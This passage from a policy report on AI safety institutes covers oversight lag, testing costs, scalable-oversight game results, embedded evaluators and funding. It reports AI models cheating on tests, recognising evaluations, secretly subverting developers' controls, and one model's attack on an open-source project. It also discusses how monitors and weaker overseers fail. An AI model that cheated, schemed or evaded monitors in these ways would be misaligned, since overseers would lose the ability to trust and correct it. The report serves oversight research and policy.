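In the lag model, the frontier's lead depends on the overseer's lag and the technology's doubling time. AISI has measured both for cyber skills. It tracks the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months.

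AISI found that the best open models it tested in mid-2026 matched closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An overseer with no access to closed models would lag the frontier by at least as much as these open models do. The table shows the factor by which the frontier would then be ahead.

| Doubling time for cyber tasks | 4 months behind | 7 months behind |
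|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 2.9 months (if models may write more) | 2.6 | 5.2 |

The last row is a rough adjustment for a higher limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. AISI's standard test stops a model after 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million. If the same ratio applies to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time falls to about 2.9 months. The higher limit also raised the estimated task length at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold difference is larger than any gap in the table, so stopping models too early can make a tester underestimate the frontier more than being half a year behind would.

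These figures are also uncertain because AISI had almost run out of hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed better than the 4.7-month trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Leaving out any single earlier model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5 months. METR's results for software tasks, a broader skill, imply 4.2 months.

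The lag may also lengthen again, because the open models had caught up only with closed models from before the jump in April 2026. The British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release that July, was well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

Four to seven months is a short time for a regulator, since the flash crash inquiry took nearly five. A developer can add safeguards to a dangerous closed model or withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open model with the same abilities once people have downloaded it. An overseer that takes as long as the flash crash inquiry could finish at about the time the ability it was studying becomes available to everyone.

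### Harm that may come only once

Tax authorities and antivirus makers learn from large numbers of small violations. Each one they miss does little damage, and they can use it to improve the next check. This approach works badly if the first serious failure is a disaster. AISI warns that a single attempt by a highly capable model to attack the systems around it could do significant harm.

Small tests often miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run in 1,000. A test of 122 runs, like AISI's in July, would have only an 11% chance of showing it. To have a 95% chance, the tester would need about 3,000 runs. If customers ran the model a million times a day, it would do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times a day.

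Like AI overseers, bank supervisors and aviation regulators worry mainly about rare disasters. Bank supervisors responded partly by setting limits that apply before anything goes wrong, such as minimum capital. AI overseers have no equivalent measure of how much protection a model needs.

Overseers of AI have near misses and minor violations to learn from. Cheating in tests is common enough to count, and AISI's July incident exposed a dangerous pattern without causing known harm. Nobody has established whether the rate of minor cheating predicts rare, severe cheating. If it does, these overseers could learn in much the same way as tax authorities.

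### How much worse does a weaker overseer do?

Research on scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, offers some evidence of how fast oversight gets worse as the gap in ability widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between two players of unequal ability, and measures how AI models of different strength perform in four such games: Mafia (a party game about finding hidden enemies), Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames.

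The framework uses Elo scores, which chess players know as ratings. If the overseer is D points behind in a game, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

A gap in general ability need not produce an equal gap in skill at the game. The table shows the overseer's chance of winning under three assumed relationships between general ability and skill at the game.

| Gap in general ability | Game gap is half as large | Game gap is equal | Game gap is twice as large |
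|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 43% | 36% | 24% |
| 200 points | 36% | 24% | 9% |
| 400 points | 24% | 9% | 1% |

These are worked examples rather than the measured results, but they show why the choice of task matters so much. With a 400-point gap, the overseer wins almost a quarter of the time at one kind of game and almost never at another.

Engels also found that skill at a game levels off at both ends. Slight improvement doesn't help a very weak model, because it still cannot play, or a very strong one, because it already plays about as well as the game allows. If both players have reached the upper level, the stronger one's extra ability doesn't help it. Confirming a bank balance with the bank is a task of this kind, and an overseer should look for more of them.

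The paper also studies nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Suppose the strongest model is 400 points ahead of the overseer, but the rules favour the overseer by 400 points, so the overseer wins half the time. With one model halfway between them, each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three models in between, all four checks succeed only 52% of the time. Smaller steps make each check easier but add more chances to fail, so there is a best number of steps. Adding layers of review inside an institute could fail for the same reason.

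These games are a poor guide to how institutions will do. Both players in a game accept fixed rules, and the overseer has to win with what it can see. A public body with the right powers can change the rules by demanding records, interviewing staff, hiring outside help or refusing to let a product go on sale until someone explains it, as CARB did with Volkswagen. The opponent in these games also always tries to win, while companies sometimes help their overseers.

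Institutions also fail in ways that the games leave out. An institution can lose access to what it oversees because of a trade dispute, or keep an old risk decision in force because nobody has put it on an agenda. The game results are more informative about the monitors that institutes and companies already use, since those are AI models checking other models.

### Where AI is the easier case

Tax authorities have far more taxpayers than they can audit, whereas only a few companies build frontier models. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have committed to working with AISI under agreements with the UK government, so the institute can come close to checking every important model. In the deterrence model, the frequency of checks is then no longer the main limit, so the quality of each check and the penalty for failing it matter more. But a single company that refuses to cooperate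 can hide a large part of the frontier.

Overseers can also copy a model and run it again. The SEC could not rerun the flash crash without one large seller. AISI gave seven models the same task, then recreated the July incident and varied the circumstances to see what Mythos 5 would do. Few regulators can run such experiments on what they are investigating. The method works only while the developer keeps the model and lets the overseer use it, and a simulation may not reproduce what the model would do to real people.

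AI developers sometimes want to be tested, because they would rather learn of a way around their safeguards from AISI than from an attacker. A seller of tax schemes gains nothing from telling HMRC how the schemes work. Anthropic analysed the July incident itself and published its findings on the same day as AISI, although they reflected badly on its model. But companies have less reason to welcome a finding that would delay a profitable release, and AISI has no power to make them allow tests that might produce one.

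An institute that works with several rival developers can also see patterns that none of them can see alone. AISI compared models from two developers and found that the more capable ones did not cheat more often, which suggests that training methods matter more than capability. After Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project, AISI reported similar simulated attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It has also tested the internal monitors of more than one frontier company. Antivirus makers get a similar benefit by exchanging samples, but AI developers are likely to guard details of their models more closely. An institute may therefore learn of a weakness in one company's safeguards that it cannot describe to the others.

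Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker on technical matters because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. But for the same reason, its own government cannot stop American companies from shutting it out.

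## What technical capacity would an AI safety institute need?

The technical capacity an AI safety institute needs depends on its job. Engineers can test a model before its release if they have enough computing power and the developer cooperates. To explain why a company's AI agents broke into someone else's systems, they also need preserved records and employees who are required to answer questions, and the developer may not offer either.

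The table covers five jobs that governments and outside experts want these institutes to do. No published standard sets out what each job requires, so the entries are estimates based on how AISI, CAISI and METR have worked. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Job | Staff | Computing and facilities | Access | Legal power | Must it be in-house? |
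|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run tests | Machine-learning engineers, specialists in cyber attacks and biology | Up to millions of dollars of model use a year, isolated test networks, a high-security cluster if the institute holds weights | The model before release, with and without safeguards | None while developers cooperate | Only tests that use secret data |
| Check a company's safety claims | Alignment researchers, auditors | Modest, usually on the company's own machines | Training records, internal logs, monitors, staff | A right to see records and interview people | No, if the institute picks the checkers |
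| Track models in internal use | A few engineers and analysts | Secure storage, very little computing | Notice of each new model and major change | A duty on developers to notify | Yes |
| Investigate incidents | Security investigators, people who can analyse agents' transcripts | Bursts of heavy model use, secure storage for evidence | Transcripts, the model involved, staff | A duty to report and keep evidence, power to compel answers | A core team, with outside help |
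| Advise whoever can act | Senior scientists who can brief ministers | A room for classified briefings | The results of the other work | None for the institute, but someone must be able to act | Yes |

Checking safety claims takes much deeper access than testing a model. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, gives an example. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) deals with the risk that a model secretly subverts its developer's controls, and lists four claims that a developer must be able to make. Each seems to need a different kind of access:

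- Training did not reward subversion. A checker needs to see how the developer trained and scored the model.
- Thorough tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it. A checker needs the model and enough computing to repeat the tests.
- The model never attempted it in internal use. A checker needs the logs of the company's own agents.
- Someone would notice if the model reasoned about it. A checker needs permission to try to get past the company's monitors.

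An institute that receives a model for a few weeks before release can check little beyond the claim about tests.

Investigators need AI tools to get through the records, and people who know when to distrust those tools. Even routine testing produces a lot to read. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 test transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long.

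An institute can contract out much of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors between AI developers and the US agencies that judge their models. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. The proposal responds to an arrangement in which the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a classified test and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. An institute would still need enough expertise of its own to choose contractors and judge their work.

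### What a thorough test costs

Testers could once stop an AI agent early without missing much because, as AISI explains, many older models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models keep making progress, so their measured ability now depends heavily on how many tokens the test allows.

AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when the token limit was 10 million or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. On software engineering tests, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25%. More tokens did not help on a set of health questions, where every model reached its best score within the usual limit, probably because a model can check whether its code runs but not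 whether its medical advice is right.

The number of tokens an agent needs for a task also rises almost in proportion to the time a person would take. AISI roughly estimates thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. If that relationship holds and the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, the tokens needed to test the hardest tasks will multiply by 3.5 to 6 each year. Cheaper tokens and more efficient models should offset some of that growth, but a fixed computing budget may soon buy only shallow tests.

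Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each task is run 10 times, and each run uses 100 million tokens. At $5 per million tokens, each run costs $500 and the whole test costs $500,000. Twenty such tests would use up CAISI's yearly appropriation. If each run used a billion tokens, a single test would cost $5 million, or half the appropriation. Runs that large are plausible, since AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens while rebuilding an existing program from scratch.

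The $5 price may be too high, because agents reread the same text many times and developers usually charge much less for text that a model has just processed. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack with Opus 4.5 at $85, so 1,000 runs would cost $85,000. Developers may also let testers use a model for free, but then they decide how thorough the test can be.

Testers can save money by doing fewer runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool called optstop, which decides during a test whether more runs are worth paying for:

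1. As results come in, the tool calculates a range that probably contains the model's true score, both for each task and for the whole group of tasks.
2. It stops testing a task or group when this range is narrow enough, or when further runs no longer change it.
3. If neither happens, it completes all the planned runs.
4. If the model seems to succeed less than 1% of the time, the tool demands more evidence before stopping, because one rare success may be exactly what the testers are looking for.

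*Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, reports that the tool cut planned runs by 57% to 97% across nine settings, with 200 questions and 10 repeats, without changing the overall conclusions. The table applies those reductions to the example of 1,000 runs.

| Tokens per run | All 1,000 runs | If optstop removes 57% | If optstop removes 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $12,500 | $5,375 | $375 |
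| 50 million | $250,000 | $107,500 | $7,500 |
| 100 million | $500,000 | $215,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 billion | $5 million | $2.15 million | $150,000 |

AISI tried the tool on public tests of subjects such as maths, science and writing, so the savings may be smaller for agents doing long tasks. The tool helps least with rare dangers. Looking for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs, which would cost $1.5 million at $500 each, and testers can stop early only if the behaviour appears.

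### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Testing a finished model more thoroughly would not reveal what it did during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on company procedures that testers cannot learn about from the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

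Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR had begun to get this access at Anthropic by mid-October and will publish its risk assessments.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

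Private funding for evaluation far exceeds any government institute's budget. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is about $200 million a year each, or 20 times CAISSI's appropriation. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

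An institute could place its own people inside developers quite cheaply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. Two evaluators at each of five developers would then cost $3.5 million a year, which even CAISSI could probably afford. Getting access would be harder, because no US law gives CAISSI a right of entry.

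Access might still achieve little if a company gives evaluators' findings little weight in its decisions, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns about embedded evaluations.

### What the main proposals would buy

Four American proposals would go well beyond CAISI's present budget or powers. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which uses figures from mid-2025, proposes turning CAISI into a larger centre called CAISI+. IFP has costed a limited and a fully equipped version of the existing centre. The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI a role in supervising private auditors (*Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation.

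| Proposal | Money | What it would buy | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80 to 150 technical staff, a high-security cluster, direct warnings to the president | New legal powers, which it leaves for study |
| IFP, limited | $26 million a year | Basic tests and standards | Many secondary duties, and most work with industry and other countries |
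| IFP, equipped | $84 million a year | All the centre's duties under the government's AI Action Plan | New legal powers, and a separate budget for a high-security building |
| Draft Act | $100 million a year for 2027–29, plus fees | Licensed auditors, incident reports, higher pay for experts | Power to block a model |
| Amodei's outline | No figure | Mandatory tests, embedded evaluators, power to block releases and training | A budget and staff for the body that would do the work |

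Security probably accounts for most of the cost of setting up CAISI+. The memo suggests a cluster of only 128 to 512 advanced chips. Renting 512 for a year would cost about $6.7 million at $1.50 per chip per hour, a plausible price for an older Nvidia chip. But some tests require the institute to hold a developer's model weights, which hostile governments would want to steal. The memo therefore recommends a facility that has no connection to outside networks and can withstand attacks by other states. It says neither existing data centres nor AI companies are secure enough.

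IFP's plan is mainly to hire people. By its own ratios, the equipped version would pay for about 185 staff and leave roughly $5.7 million a year for computing. One test at a billion tokens a run could use nearly all of that. The computing budget therefore looks too small for the tests AISI now recommends, unless developers provide free use of their models. IFP notes that the White House has requested $27 million for the centre in 2027, which is close to the cost of the limited version.

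The draft Act would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone might die or be seriously hurt. Fines could reach $1 million a day. That is less than OpenAI spent on research and development in an average half hour of 2025, so a rich developer might pay the fine if compliance were costly. Transformer points out that the draft does not force companies to follow their auditors' recommendations. Roll Call reports that the centre's authority would end three years after the Act passed. That would make it harder to recruit people who want a career there.

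Amodei's outline proposes the strongest powers. Stanton (2026) summarises it in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each model, and the government could block any release, internal use or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The outline would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, possibly with a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors.

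The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The gap suggests there is a limit to what a competing company will do voluntarily, even when its chief executive wants more.

### A levy or a yearly budget?

CAISSI depends on Congress for its funding each year, and supporters have found that funding hard to increase. In June 2026 some House members tried to authorise far more, but a procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million, according to Transformer. Even the $100 million in the draft Act would be only an authorisation, so Congress would still have to decide later whether to provide the money.

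A levy on developers could raise enough without burdening them much. The $84 million for IFP's equipped version is about 0.4% of what OpenAI alone spent on research and development in 2025, and several companies would share the cost. It also seems fair for firms to pay for the oversight their products need. The draft Act would take a small step in this direction by letting the centre charge fees to large developers and their auditors.

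An overseer that depends on fees from the firms it oversees may start to treat them as customers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw US savings banks until 2011, was funded by their fees. Some lenders could choose their regulator by changing their charter type, and Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the office in 2007. Washington Mutual, which supplied more than a tenth of the office's income, collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in US history. Congress voted to abolish the office two years later. With so few frontier developers, one company could easily supply a third of an AI institute's income.

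A yearly budget at least makes legislators ask whether the institute is useful, while a body with a guaranteed income can grow without that review. The best arrangement is probably a levy on every developer above a certain size, with the formula fixed in law, and a multi-year budget set by the legislature. No developer could then reduce the institute's income by leaving or complaining. The law should state clearly who pays, because the dispute over the Consolidated Audit Trail showed that firms will fight a vague funding rule in court. The CAISI+ memo suggests a five-year authorisation with an independent review after three years, which would work with either source of money.

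### Objections to a stronger institute

An AI safety institute needs only a few of the senior technical staff whom AI companies would pay millions, though sceptics doubt that a government can hire or keep such people. The think tank IFP assumes a flat salary of $195,200 in its budget and concedes that this is too low for them. If 20 of them cost $1 million each instead of $350,000, the $84 million budget would rise by $13 million, or about 15%. Civil service pay rules are therefore a bigger obstacle than the total cost, and the draft Act would relax them for critical experts. AISI has shown that some very good people will accept much less than they could earn elsewhere. Many may not stay long, so an institute needs written methods and enough overlap between staff that one resignation doesn't end a line of work.

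Testing can also give false assurance. A model may pass because the testers stopped it too early or because it recognised the test, and the public may hear only that the government checked it. An institute can reduce this problem by reporting how a score changes with the number of tokens the model may use, as AISI now recommends. It can also refuse to certify any model as safe, since a test can show danger much more convincingly than it can show safety. Companies will still quote the favourable parts of a report, and I see no rule that would entirely prevent it.

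Working closely with companies can make an overseer too sympathetic to them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favours regulation but objects to leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Embedded evaluators are especially likely to become too sympathetic because they work alongside the people they judge. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, which is a sensible minimum. A public body that chose the evaluators could go further by rotating them between companies. Keeping evaluators at a distance would protect their independence, but they would miss most of what happens before release.

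New powers could delay useful products, and politicians could abuse them. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that applies to every developer would hurt each of them less, because none would fall behind the others, though customers would still wait longer and foreign rivals could catch up. Amodei would respond to foreign rivals by tightening export controls on chips and protecting model weights from theft.

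The risk of political abuse already exists. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, without any law designed for the purpose. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process, which could include written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal. Such a process would probably restrain a government more than the current ad hoc approach does. It would offer less protection if the staff who supplied the institute's evidence answered to the White House and could not publish.

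### Which capacities depend on legal power?

Some of an institute's work is useful even if the institute cannot compel anyone. Developers have wanted to know about weaknesses in their safeguards, so they have often fixed the ones AISI found. An institute can also test open models and share its tools and methods with other testers. Its warnings can help banks or hospitals prepare for new kinds of cyber attack, whatever the developer does.

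Other work requires the power to obtain information from developers. A register of internal models is of little use if developers can leave models off it, and the omitted ones may matter most. Investigators cannot reconstruct an incident from records that a company has deleted. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, shows how much a body can do with this kind of power alone. It can compel evidence but can only recommend changes, and the Transportation Department has to respond to them within 90 days. The CAISI+ memo mentions the board as a possible template for investigating AI incidents.

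The power to halt AI development matters when a developer disagrees with an institute's finding or would lose a lot of money by acting on it. If an institute concludes that a training run is too dangerous to continue, its conclusion is only advice unless someone can force the developer to stop. Similarly, a company under pressure could shorten a waiting period that nobody can enforce. A minister, regulator or court could hold this power instead of the institute, as long as the law requires them to consider the institute's evidence and gives them time to do so.

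The high-security cluster is the most expensive item to buy without the legal power to obtain model weights. Its main purpose is to hold weights that developers now keep to themselves and may never share voluntarily. But it takes a long time to build, so a government that waits for a law before starting could have the right to examine a model before it has a secure place to store it. It is reasonable to plan the facility early, but governments should probably hold back most of the construction money until developers have a duty to hand over the weights.
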